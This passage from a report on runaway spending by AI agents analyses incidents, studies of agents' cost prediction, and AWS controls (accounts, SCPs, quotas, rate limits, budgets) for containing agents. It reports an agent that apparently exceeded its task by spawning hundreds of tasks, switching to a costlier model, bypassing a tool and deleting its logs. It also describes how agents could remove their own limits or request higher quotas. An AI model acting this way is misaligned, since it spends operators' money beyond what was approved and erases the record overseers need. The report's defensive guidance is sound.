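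Agents can also act faster than people can review. Malhotra describes a clean-up agent that used his credential to delete about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, after a faulty filter matched every job instead of a few. Reviewing each deletion for 15 seconds would have taken a person 50 minutes. Operators who want their agents to work quickly are unlikely to accept that delay, and people who click "approve" hundreds of times tend to stop reading. Human review is more useful when it is rare and covers the total, for example when the next launch would take the day's spending past $50. Even then, it can't stop charges from a machine that is already running or from other people's downloads.

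There is some reason to hope that a better model would stop overspending by itself, since it would be more likely to choose a cheap machine, notice a duplicate stack and clean up after a test. But it can act only on the information it has. The model has information about its own task, while the surrounding software holds the running total, a gap that Zhang and colleagues call "local cost blindness". They argue that without an explicit signal about cost, the model favours whatever looks like progress on the task. AWS's reply to a launch request contains no price, and its billing data can be a day old. A careful model could look up prices and keep its own count, but it would miss another agent's spending on the same account unless it searched for it.

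Telling the model to be careful doesn't guarantee that it will be. Malhotra, an engineer, estimated in a talk that a sentence in an agent's instruction file works about 80% of the time, though the estimate covers more than spending. At that rate, an agent making ten independent decisions would follow the instruction every time in only about 11% of cases. At 99% reliability, the figure for a hundred decisions would be about 37%. A better model lowers the expected bill, but only a limit outside the model can lower the largest possible bill.

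## What incidents and tests show about agents that overspend

The DN42 bill is one case with one main source, so it can't show what usually makes agents overspend. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gathers many more cases from GitHub, where users report faults in open-source projects. The charges in these cases were for calls to language models, not for rented machines, but some of the same faults, such as repeating a step that keeps failing, would run up charges for machines too.

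### A catalogue of 110 reports

Khan, an independent researcher, chose 21 projects that people use to build or run agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars from GitHub users, and either had a setting for budgets or token limits or had a report whose title mentioned cost overruns or runaway spending. Khan searched the projects' public lists of faults and requests for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search found 167 candidate reports, and Khan kept 110, each of which mentioned a loss of money or a jump in token use, described a specific fault, or included a maintainer's admission of the wider problem.

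Khan counts 63 of the 110 reports as confirmed incidents, meaning a user reported an overrun and described symptoms that others could reproduce. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that the software had no working budget control. In 14 more, users requested one, and the last 5 combine a request with a partial report of an overrun. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026.

The table gives Khan's eight mechanisms. The counts cover all 110 entries, including those that are not incidents.

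| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor reporting of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth in the text sent with each call | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several other agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model supplier that the framework silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

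Retry loops make up about a quarter of the entries. Poor cost reporting comes second. It lets other faults run longer because the operator doesn't notice them, though it adds nothing to the bill by itself.

Most of the recorded losses are small. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days when the program got stuck in a loop trying to shorten its conversation history. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call. That call would cost up to $6 at the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier. The largest loss, about $2,150, dominates the catalogue's total.

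The DN42 bill was three times that amount. Rented machines may cost more than model calls, but public reports could also leave out larger losses, because a company that loses $50,000 is more likely to call its supplier than to describe the loss on a public website.

Many projects fixed the fault within a day or two of the report. Khan found no case in which a project had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it, but a search of fault reports was unlikely to find one because people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

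### How reliable the counts are

Khan asked a second person to classify the reports without seeing the first set of labels, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters first classified each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%, where chance would have produced about 35%. This gives a kappa of 0.837, which is very good agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

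That score doesn't confirm the figure of 63 incidents. Khan links the two in one part of the paper but explains elsewhere that the division into 63, 28, 14 and 5 is a separate, coarser grouping. The raters also had most trouble telling unfixed bugs from feature requests. Somebody who asks "Can we control X?" may have lost money already or may just want a new setting. The number of confirmed incidents could therefore be several higher or lower.

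The two raters agreed less about mechanisms, with a kappa of 0.44. They were fairly consistent on poor cost reporting (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65), but other groups overlap. If an agent retries a failed step 50 times and adds each error message to its conversation, one rater could reasonably call this a retry loop and another could call it growing text. It is therefore uncertain whether retry loops are the largest group, and Khan treats the eight groups as exploratory.

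The catalogue also can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan picked projects partly for having reports of overspending. As a check, Khan read 186 reports from 20 popular agent projects chosen without that filter and found qualifying reports in 12 of the projects. One person rated these reports, often from a title and a first comment. Even if the ratings are right, one user's overspending is enough to count a project with thousands of users as affected. The result suggests that overspending is widespread among projects, but doesn't show that it is common among their users.

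### Can agents predict what they will spend?

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell how much of a budget they still need. The researchers recorded an agent working on a task without a budget limit, then replayed the recording to the same model one step at a time, with a summary of what it had used so far. At each step, the model had to give a lower and an upper bound for the amount still needed, or declare the task impossible. The researchers could check each answer against the rest of the recording. For example, if the agent went on to use another 800 tokens, a prediction of 700 to 900 was correct and a prediction of 300 to 500 was too optimistic.

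They did this in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the agent has to push boxes onto targets. In Search-R1 it has to answer questions that need several searches, and in SWE-bench it has to fix faults in real software. In Warehouse it manages a company's stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and space. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

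The best models at the tasks were often not the best at predicting costs. On SWE-bench, Opus fixed 71.9% of the faults but gave a correct cost range only 30.3% of the time, while GPT-5.2 fixed 57.8% and gave a correct range 44.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues found an overall correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The paper describes this figure inconsistently. The introduction relates task success to how often a range was correct, while the results section relates it to how well a model recognised which tasks it could still finish. The paper also mentions 20 combinations of model and environment, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves 15. The correlation calculated from the published results for those 15 is roughly 0.45 on either measure. That is still modest, and 15 points are too few to estimate it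 precisely. An operator can at least conclude that a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it estimates cost.

Every model in every environment underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. If cloud agents behave this way, an agent attempting a hopeless deployment would spend most of the money before asking for help.

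Even so, the models' warnings would be useful if a program acted on them. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would be largest for GPT-5.2, but it also had the most false alarms, labeling the task impossible in 6.6% of its checks on successful runs.

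Training improved some of these judgements. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on worked examples from Sokoban, and its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder. The model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before any training and 47% of the time after further training by trial and reward. Trial and reward without the worked examples failed because the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

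The 47% that Lin and colleagues present as a ceiling applies only to Sokoban. In Warehouse, the trained model's ranges for cost were right 78.5% of the time. On SWE-bench, which is closest to the work of a coding agent, none of its ranges were right. Models trained on one task also kept only 17% to 36% of their score when the researchers moved them to another, so a model that has learned to budget for puzzles would probably need training again before it could budget for cloud deployments.

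A simple formula often predicted future spending as well as a model did. In Warehouse, the formula multiplied the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left. If an agent has spent $400 in 4 of 12 turns, the formula predicts another $800. A program outside the model can easily calculate this if it knows how many turns remain. That number is fixed in Warehouse, but a coding agent may need 10 more steps or 200.

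BAGEN was easier than real cloud work in two respects. The models received an up-to-date total at every step, which AWS doesn't give an agent, and each prompt told them to consider cost. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test for that separately from their ability to finish the work.

### The accounting agent: $50,000 in under an hour

The most expensive incident with a reputable source comes from Google's security company Mandiant, which published *AI risk and resilience* (2026) in September. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes one of Mandiant's case studies, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

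Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the same report. A global financial-services company had assigned the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value, the marker a database uses for missing data. It called a formatting tool, the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the value. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, which would explain how a loop over one record disrupted live transactions. Churchill works for a company that runs its own agents and sells advice about them, so his version is weaker evidence than Mandiant's.

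The accounting agent made at least four calls a second, at an average cost of about $3.33 each. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, and two colleagues ran about 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for 30 days. Together, the copies made 7.6 million requests for $1.3 million, or about three requests a second at 17 cents each. The accounting agent alone made calls faster than all the copies combined, and each of its calls cost about 20 times as much.

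A single agent that waits for each reply before making its next call could hardly keep up this pace with long prompts, so the agent probably made many calls at once or used a paid service that answers quickly. At $3 per million tokens, a $3.33 call would need about 1.1 million input tokens, so the company may also have been using a more expensive model. Help Net Security doesn't name the service that charged for the calls. The case is good evidence that a loop can cost tens of thousands of dollars within an hour, but outsiders can't check the bill because the company is anonymous.

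Anyone relying on billing data with a one-day delay would not have seen the first charge until long after the whole $50,000 was spent.

### The Codex session: 826 tasks and an estimated $78,000

A larger figure, $78,000, comes from a much weaker source. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), an OpenAI user gave Codex a single prompt on 10 July 2026 to check the design of a product's user interface. Codex then started 826 further tasks, which spread to sign-in systems, security and release work, and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. The user had set no spending limits and made the incident public in September.

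Cross writes for a small news site and doesn't name the user. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the story, and the $78,000 is an estimate of the tokens' value, which may not be what OpenAI charged. Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its logs. The user recovered basic information about roughly 2,550 older conversation threads, but not the record of what the agent did, so the story can't be checked.

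The numbers are possible but odd. One group of 104 tasks supposedly used 147.9 billion tokens. Steinberger said the 603 billion tokens his agents used would have cost about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive mode, or roughly 50 cents per million tokens. At that price, the 104 tasks would have cost about $74,000, or about $700 each. This leaves only $4,000 for the other 722 tasks, or less than $6 each. One explanation is that the counters on the user's computer counted some text more than once.

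There is better evidence that Codex could have run away like this. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* that a Codex session could run helper agents in parallel, but that nothing added up their token use. The developers began adding a shared budget in the 0.147 test versions, but the user was running 0.144, which had no total to compare with a limit if the main agent kept starting helpers.

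The switch to a more expensive model is harder to explain. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, writes that helpers ran on the same model and setting as their parent, because the tool for starting them had no field for choosing another. Helpers started from a GPT-5.5 session should therefore have stayed on GPT-5.5. The main agent might have changed models first, or bypassed the tool and started separate copies of Codex from the command line. Vaughan cites a user's report that GPT-5.6 Sol bypassed the tool in this way. The general mechanism is therefore credible, but the 826 tasks and the $78,000 remain one user's claim.

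### The Semafor editor's $5 top-ups

The clearest first-hand account is of the smallest of these bills. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had charged $5 again and again, on some days more than 20 times. Albergotti had asked Codex to revive an old project, and the agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. It ran on a remote computer with an unreliable connection, so Albergotti wasn't checking it.

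Each time the credit ran out, OpenAI automatically sold the account another $5 of credit. Albergotti had never set a limit on how often this could happen, and the bill came to just under $500, or about 100 top-ups. Prepaid credit normally limits a loss to the amount paid in advance, but automatic top-ups remove that protection.

Albergotti saw the charges directly and had no obvious reason to invent a story of personal carelessness, but the cause is less certain. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". A model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why a failure happened, so this one deserves little weight. The repeated reviews of the same data are a more useful clue.

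### Loops, oversized plans, delegation and missing limits

The accounting agent's loop began with an error, but an agent can also loop while it waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes this happening in a mode where Codex keeps working towards a goal. When Codex was waiting for a long job, the program restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the model checked the job again. Each check sent the model the whole conversation, which could be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

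An agent with a 300,000-token conversation that checks once a minute for an hour sends 18 million tokens, which cost $54 at $3 per million before discounts. A limit on failed attempts would not stop it, because nothing has failed. The software company Relux Works found that 52 of its 3,808 Codex sessions used this mode and consumed half of all input tokens. Some of the difference must come from the work itself, since people are likely to use the mode for longer jobs.

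An oversized plan can be expensive even if the agent carries it out only once and without errors. When the DN42 agent launched its first five machines, every launch succeeded, but its choice of machine was wasteful. To catch this, the operator would have had to question the plan before the launch or compare the spend rate with what the job was worth.

A very large bill may also be what the operator wanted. Steinberger deliberately ran his agents without regard to cost, and his employer, OpenAI, covered the $1.3 million. About $1 million of that came from the faster mode. An agent that turned on the same mode without being asked would have produced the same charges for the same requests, so somebody looking at the bill would need to know what the operator had approved to tell the two cases apart.

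Delegating work to helper agents multiplies what the main agent already spends. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, describes Codex copying the main agent's whole conversation to each helper by default. If that conversation is 200,000 tokens long, ten helpers receive 2 million input tokens in total before they do any work. When the helpers also use the main agent's model and setting, as Vaughan describes, even a trivial job like renaming a file is charged at the highest price.

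Missing limits let a loop, a bad plan or too many helpers keep running up the bill, but unlike those causes, they don't start the spending. A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. The same forum post recommends a Codex setting that allows at most two helpers to run at once. This slows the spending, but an agent could still start 826 helpers, two at a time.

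## Setting a ceiling with separate accounts, permissions, quotas and rate limits

An operator can set several limits before the agent makes its first call. AWS enforces them when a request arrives, so they don't depend on billing data, which can be a day old. The operator should start by giving the agent its own account, because a quota applies to a whole account.

### A separate account

AWS customers can group several accounts into an organisation. One of them, the management account, pays for all of them and sets rules for the others, called member accounts. InfoQ advises operators to run each agent in its own member account, so they can forbid expensive machines there without affecting other work.

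Quotas are another reason to separate the accounts. If an agent shares an account with a company's website, the two also share a vCPU quota in each region. A low quota could stop the website from adding machines on a busy day, but a high one lets the agent start too many. A runaway agent could also use up the whole quota and leave none for the website.

A separate account doesn't cap spending by itself, because the operator still owes whatever the agent spends there. The separation fails if the agent can reach other accounts, so it should have no credentials for them and no permission to assume roles in them. It also shouldn't be able to create new accounts, since each would come with fresh quotas.

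An operator with only one AWS account has to open a second one and move the agent into it before organisation-wide denials can apply to the agent. The account used to set up an organisation becomes its management account, and according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these denials don't affect users or roles there.

### Permissions by service, region and machine type

An IAM policy can restrict an agent to certain services by allowing only their operations. It can also attach conditions to an operation. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists the conditions that apply to a launch request.

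| What the operator wants to limit | Condition for it at launch? |
|---|---|
| Region | Yes |
| Machine type | Yes |
| Purchase option, such as ordinary or discounted spare capacity | Yes |
| Part of the network, and whether the machine gets a public address | Yes |
| Size, type and speed of each disk | Yes |
| Number of machines | No |
| Price | No |
| Amount already spent | No |

Two other EC2 conditions, InstanceCount and Quantity, don't limit the number of machines in an ordinary launch. InstanceCount applies to reservations of capacity for later use, and Quantity applies to rentals of whole physical servers. A policy can therefore limit what each machine costs per hour, but it cannot directly limit how many machines the agent launches or how long it keeps them.

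This policy statement denies every machine type except two small ones, with one and two vCPUs:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["ec2:RunInstances", "ec2:StartInstances"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "ec2:InstanceType": ["m8g.medium", "m8g.large"]
    }
  }
}
```

The statement covers StartInstances because an agent could otherwise launch a small machine, stop it, change it to a larger type and start it again.

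Listing the allowed machine types is safer than listing the forbidden ones. An example in the documentation of System Initiative, which makes cloud management software, blocks a set of "expensive" types. The set omits the whole m8g family, so it would not have stopped the DN42 agent from launching its 48-vCPU machines. One of its patterns, m7i.*2xlarge, blocks a machine with 8 vCPUs but allows the m7i.48xlarge, which has 192. Instruqt's *AWS SCP Policies*, written for customers who give people temporary AWS accounts, has a stricter example that allows only the t2.large.

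The condition also has to apply to the right part of the request. A launch involves an image, a network connection and disks as well as a machine, and only the machine has a type. cloudonaut's *Complete AWS IAM Reference* shows a policy that doesn't work because it attaches the machine-type condition to all these parts. The condition can't match an image or a disk, so every launch fails, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

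Other gaps are harder to spot. AWS sells spare capacity at a variable price as Spot Instances. Two of the operations for requesting them, RequestSpotInstances and RequestSpotFleet, can't be restricted by machine type, so the operator should deny both outright. An agent might also launch a small machine with a more powerful role, then run commands on it with that role's permissions. To prevent this, the operator can restrict which roles the agent may attach to a machine.

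Permissions can limit the number of machines indirectly. Each machine needs an address in a subnet, which is a section of the customer's network with a fixed block of addresses. The smallest subnet AWS allows has 16 addresses, and AWS reserves five of them. If the agent may launch machines only in that subnet, it can have at most 11 at once. With the two types above, 11 machines would cost up to 99 cents an hour, or about $24 a day.

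### Denials the agent can't change

An agent with permission to edit IAM policies can remove the limits on itself. The DN42 agent could have done this because it had full access to its operator's account. An agent can't remove limits set in a service control policy (SCP) if the operator sets the policy from a management account that the agent can't access. An SCP sets the most that any user or role in a member account may do, but doesn't grant permissions. It applies even to the root user, which by default has full control of the account.

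The operator should repeat the restrictions on region and machine type in an SCP, and deny any action that would undo them. AWS's *General examples* includes ready-made policies that stop an account from leaving the organisation and prevent changes to a chosen role. In a new kind of account called a project, so far available only to some customers, AWS applies a fixed rule against closing the account.

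Long-term purchases belong on the list too. A Reserved Instance is a commitment to pay for a machine for one or three years at a lower price. AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* gives a default limit of 20 new ones a month. An m8g.48xlarge costs about $75,500 a year at the ordinary price. With an assumed discount of 40%, 20 one-year commitments would cost about $900,000, and terminating the machines wouldn't cancel the commitments. The permission to buy Reserved Instances can be restricted only by region, so the operator has to deny it completely.

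AWS's sample policy for blocking regions needs editing before an operator uses it for an agent. Some AWS services are global and run from Northern Virginia, so the sample exempts them from the block. The exemptions include domain registration, a content delivery service that charges for egress, and AWS Marketplace, which sells other companies' software. An agent whose IAM permissions cover these services could still spend money on them. The sample also lets two administrator roles bypass the block, and the agent must not be able to use either.

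SCPs don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. AWS's automatic scaling service launches machines through such a role, so an operator who doesn't need automatic scaling should deny the agent access to that service. Someone with access to the management account can also remove the protection by accident. If they turn off SCPs for the organisation, AWS detaches every policy, and turning SCPs back on doesn't reattach them.

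Like any other permission, though, an SCP can't count how many machines the agent has launched.

### Low quotas with no right to raise them

Unlike a permission, a vCPU quota takes into account the machines already running, whichever identity launched them. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, a launch fails if it would take the account over its vCPU quota for the region.

When AWS (2019) began counting quotas in vCPUs, it set one quota for all the standard instance families and separate ones for specialised machines, such as those with graphics processors. AWS has further quotas for Spot Instances. The operator needs to check all of these in each open region, because a low quota for standard machines doesn't help much if the agent can get 200 vCPUs of Spot Instances.

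Relying on a published default quota isn't safe, because it can differ from the quota that applies, which is listed on the account's own quota page. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer reports that their account showed a quota of 5 vCPUs while AWS's FAQ gave 1,152. At about $0.045 per vCPU an hour, running 5 vCPUs costs $5.40 a day and running 1,152 costs $1,244.

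AWS's instructions cover raising a quota but not lowering one. An operator who wants a low quota can more easily open a new account and leave its quotas alone than reduce those of an old account.

The agent also needs to be unable to request higher quotas, so the operator can deny it permission to call RequestServiceQuotaIncrease or open support cases. AWS says it reviews every request for a higher EC2 quota, but its staff have no obvious way to know whether the operator wants the agent to have more machines.

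These denials don't stop EC2's automatic quota increases, which Aqua Security's *Instance vCPU On-Demand Based Limits* also describes. An agent that keeps its account close to the limit could get a higher limit that nobody requested. The operator should compare the quotas with their intended values regularly, perhaps once a week.

A vCPU quota doesn't limit the disks that terminated machines can leave behind, so an agent that repeatedly launches and terminates one machine can build up disk charges while staying within the quota. Disks have their own quotas, which the operator also needs to check.

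### Rate limits and the token bucket

Many services limit how fast a caller may send requests with a method called a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each call uses one token, and a call that finds the bucket empty fails. In t seconds, a caller can use at most the b tokens that were in the bucket at the start and the rt tokens that arrive later:

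calls ≤ b + r × t

EC2 limits API requests with separate token buckets for each account and region. According to the China-region edition of AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, the bucket for launch requests holds 5 tokens and gains 2 per second. Another bucket, which counts the machines launched, holds 1,000 tokens and also gains 2 per second. The developers of the Go programming language use the same figures, taken from AWS's general documentation, in software that manages their own EC2 machines.

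With these limits, an agent can launch 1,000 machines at once and 173,800 in a day. Running up the DN42 bill would have taken at most about 250 machines. The limits protect EC2 from bursts, but they are far too high to control one customer's spending.

A rate limit also counts cheap and expensive launches the same way. A request for 1,000 of the smallest m8g machines uses one request token and 1,000 machine tokens, and the machines cost about $45 an hour. A request for 1,000 of the largest uses the same number of tokens, but the machines cost $8,617 an hour. A vCPU quota would normally block the second request and perhaps the first, but the rate limit would allow both. Once launched, the machines keep adding charges without using more tokens.

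To limit cost, the operator has to combine the rate limit with a maximum price per hour, p, and a maximum lifetime for each machine, L:

spend ≤ (b + r × t) × p × L

Suppose an agent may launch five machines at once and then one more each hour. Each machine costs up to 9 cents an hour and is deleted after 24 hours. In a week the agent can launch 173 machines, which cost at most $374. Without the fixed lifetime, the machines keep running and the week's bill can reach about $1,350.

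AWS's limits are too generous to cap spending, so the operator has to enforce a stricter limit in a program between the agent and AWS. Go's developers put their own token buckets in front of EC2, though they used AWS's numbers. The agent must send its requests through that program and hold no AWS credentials, so that it can't call AWS directly. Requests to terminate machines should have a much looser limit, so that the agent can always clean up. AWS's own token bucket for machines terminated refills ten times as fast as its bucket for machines launched.

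A rate limit works better for services that charge by the call. With a bucket of 20 tokens that gained one every ten seconds, Mandiant's accounting agent could have made at most 380 calls in an hour. At its average of $3.33 a call, they would have cost about $1,270 instead of $50,000. That average comes from one incident, and larger calls could cost more, so an operator would also need to limit the size of each call.

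### What the agent can still spend

Exposure is the largest bill that could build up before somebody notices the spending and stops it. For an account with quotas, the operator can estimate it as:

exposure = (sum of quota × price per hour, over all resources) × hours until stopped + charges that no quota covers

For example, the DN42 agent's first stack used 240 vCPUs. At Holori's price for the m8g family, each vCPU costs about $0.045 an hour, so a quota of 240 vCPUs allows spending of about $10.80 an hour, or $260 a day. The same quota covers many instance families, so the estimate should use the highest price per vCPU that the agent's permissions allow. If the agent can choose a type that costs twice as much per vCPU, the quota allows about $520 a day.

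With 17 open regions and a quota of 240 in each, the account allows about $4,400 a day. Load balancers cost $0.0225 an hour each, so an assumed quota of 50 per region adds $27 a day in one region and $459 in 17. Spot Instances could add up to another $4,400 if their quotas were equally high, though they usually cost less than ordinary machines.

The potential bill depends as much on how long spending goes unnoticed as on the quota. If an agent starts spending on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, the $260 daily exposure in a single region grows to $648.

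Egress makes the largest difference, because the vCPU quota doesn't limit how much data a machine sends. At the 100 gigabits per second that the DN42 agent planned, egress would exceed a million gigabytes a day. That would cost about $97,000 a day ($4,050 an hour) at $0.09 per gigabyte, or $54,000 a day at AWS's lower listed rate of $0.05. The true figure is probably closer to $54,000, because AWS's rate falls with volume.

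The agent would also need more machines than their network speed suggests, because AWS generally lets large machines use only half of that speed for traffic to the internet. Five DN42-sized machines, at 22.5 gigabits per second each, would therefore send about 56 gigabits per second instead of 112.5, at a cost of up to $2,280 an hour. To reach 100, the agent would need nine machines with 432 vCPUs in total, which is more than a quota of 240 allows in one region but easily possible across several.

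Suppose the operator now gives the agent a new account with one open region, a quota of 5 vCPUs and only the two small machine types. The agent can run ordinary virtual machines but cannot use Spot Instances, load balancers or other paid services. Together, its machines cost at most $5.40 a day. But if it launched five one-vCPU machines and each sent a steady gigabit per second, the egress would cost up to $4,860 a day, about 900 times as much as the machines.

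The operator can control egress through the network conditions in the agent's permissions. These can let the agent launch machines only in a subnet with no direct route to the internet, and forbid it to create a route, an internet gateway or any other connection out. If the machines need the internet, the operator can send their traffic through a server that it manages and limits to 100 megabits per second, so that egress costs at most $97 a day.

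| Largest charge per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $4,400 | $5.40 |
| Load balancers | $459 | $0 |
| Egress | $54,000 to $97,000 | $97 |
| Total | about $59,000 to $102,000 | about $103 |

The total after the controls leaves out disks and the operator's own server, which should add a few dollars a day if the disk quotas are low. The total before the controls leaves out Spot Instances, long-term purchases and every other paid service, so an agent with full access could spend more than that total.

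An agent is unlikely to reach the upper figure by accident, because it would have to find somewhere to send a million gigabytes a day. But it could easily spend a few thousand dollars on machines alone, as the DN42 agent probably did.

### Expired credentials and running machines

Operators often give agents credentials that expire after an hour or a day. This is good practice because it limits how long a lost or misused key can do damage. When combined with a rate limit, it also limits how many machines an agent can launch. But it doesn't stop machines the agent has already launched.

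AWS checks the credential only when a request arrives, and a machine can keep running without sending one. If an agent launches five DN42-sized machines one minute before its key expires, AWS keeps charging the operator $258 a day until somebody stops the machines.

Expiry can increase the bill, because an agent that planned to clean up at the end of a job may lose its access first. If the agent gave one of its machines a role, that machine can also keep calling AWS after the agent's key expires, because AWS renews the role's credentials automatically. The operator should run the clean-up under a separate identity that doesn't expire with the agent's key and can only stop and delete resources.

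### The cost of tight limits

Low quotas block useful work as well as waste. For example, OpenShift is software that runs applications across a group of machines. Its guide *Required AWS service quotas* lists a minimum of 100 vCPUs for one installation and a default AWS quota of 5. An agent with that default can't complete the installation, and it can also waste money on model calls if it keeps trying other machine types and regions.

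Spare quota in an agent's account raises the possible bill. General advice on quotas, however, is meant to prevent shortages. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, for example, tells customers to allow for traffic spikes and failures when they choose a quota. That makes sense for a website that has to stay up, but an agent's test environment can usually wait while a person decides whether it needs more.

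Those decisions take engineers' time. If an agent needs ten exceptions a month and each takes an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour, the limits cost $500 a month. If they cut the largest daily machine bill from $4,400 to about $5, they pay for themselves by preventing one such bill about every nine months. An agent that only runs small jobs would need far fewer exceptions, so the case for tight limits would be stronger.

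Separate accounts add work too. With 20 agents, the operator has 20 accounts to open, check and close. SCPs reduce the effort because one policy can cover a group of accounts. According to Towards the Cloud, a consultant's site, a customer has been able to attach ten SCPs to each group or account since May 2026, which leaves room for general rules and exceptions. The operator still has to test them, and AWS recommends moving accounts into a restricted group a few at a time in case a policy blocks something important. Quotas take more work because somebody has to check them for each account and region.

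Denying unused regions, long-term purchases and Marketplace orders causes almost no trouble, because few agents have a legitimate need for them. A low vCPU quota is much more likely to get in the way. If an agent occasionally needs 100 vCPUs, the operator can keep a second account with that quota and give the agent access only for the job. The agent could spend up to $108 a day on machines in that account while it has access, and the quota in its usual account could stay at 5.

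## Budgets, alerts and spending caps: what they stop and when

Most operators would rather set a limit in dollars than in machines (quotas) or requests (rate limits). The simplest tool is a budget alert, a message the provider sends when recorded or forecast cost passes a threshold, but it doesn't stop any spending. A budget action is an automatic step, such as removing permissions or stopping machines, taken when cost passes the threshold. With a hard cap, the provider refuses chargeable use beyond the limit. All three depend on how quickly the provider can work out what a customer has spent.

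### How old the numbers are

When a machine runs for an hour, the cloud service that provides it records that hour. A billing system collects these records from every service and region, applies prices and discounts, and adds the result to the account's total. The budget system can compare the total with a threshold only after these steps. The billing delay is the time between using a resource and its cost appearing in the billing data.

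AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. The billing data behind them can be slower, since AWS only promises to update it at least once a day. According to an answer to *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data* on AWS's support forum, the full cost of a day may not be available until two days later, depending on the customer's time zone. AWS tells customers that their costs may pass a threshold before it can notify them.

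AWS also offers anomaly detection, which compares spending with the account's usual pattern, so the operator doesn't have to choose a threshold. But it works from billing data too, so it can't flag a charge until it appears there. InfoQ recommends monitoring a single service, such as Bedrock, instead of the account total, because this shortens the wait for an alert.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its keys and ran up $14,000 on Bedrock in one day. That averages $583 an hour, or the agency's usual monthly bill about every minute and a half. The agency found out when its card was charged.

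### How far spending overshoots a budget

If spending continues at a steady rate until the provider stops it, the final bill is:

final bill = budget + spend rate × delay

The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour, so it would have used up a $100 budget in 22 minutes. The table shows the final bill for that budget at three spend rates. The highest rate is close to the cost of sending 100 gigabits per second to the internet.

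| Spend rate | 10-minute delay | 1-hour delay | 8-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | $102 | $110 | $180 | $340 |
| $272 an hour | $145 | $372 | $2,276 | $6,628 |
| $4,000 an hour | $767 | $4,100 | $32,100 | $96,100 |

With a 24-hour delay, the budget would have saved the DN42 operator nothing, because they shut the agent down after about a day anyway. A smaller budget wouldn't have helped much either, because halving it to $50 takes only $50 off any figure in the table.

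The rate in the formula should be the rate during the delay, which may be higher than the rate when spending crossed the threshold. Suppose the DN42 agent's spending had climbed steadily from nothing to $544 an hour over the day, which gives the same average. It would have crossed $100 after about three hours. After an eight-hour delay, the total would have been about $1,360, less than in the table because the agent would have spent less in the early hours. But if the rate had kept climbing through a 24-hour delay, the bill would have passed $8,200.

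Alerts add a further delay because a person has to read them and respond. If an alert arrives at midnight and the operator sees it at 8 a.m., those eight hours cost another $2,176 at the DN42 rate. AWS sends each actual-spending alert only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so an operator who misses it gets no reminder. Setting several thresholds gives the operator more chances to notice.

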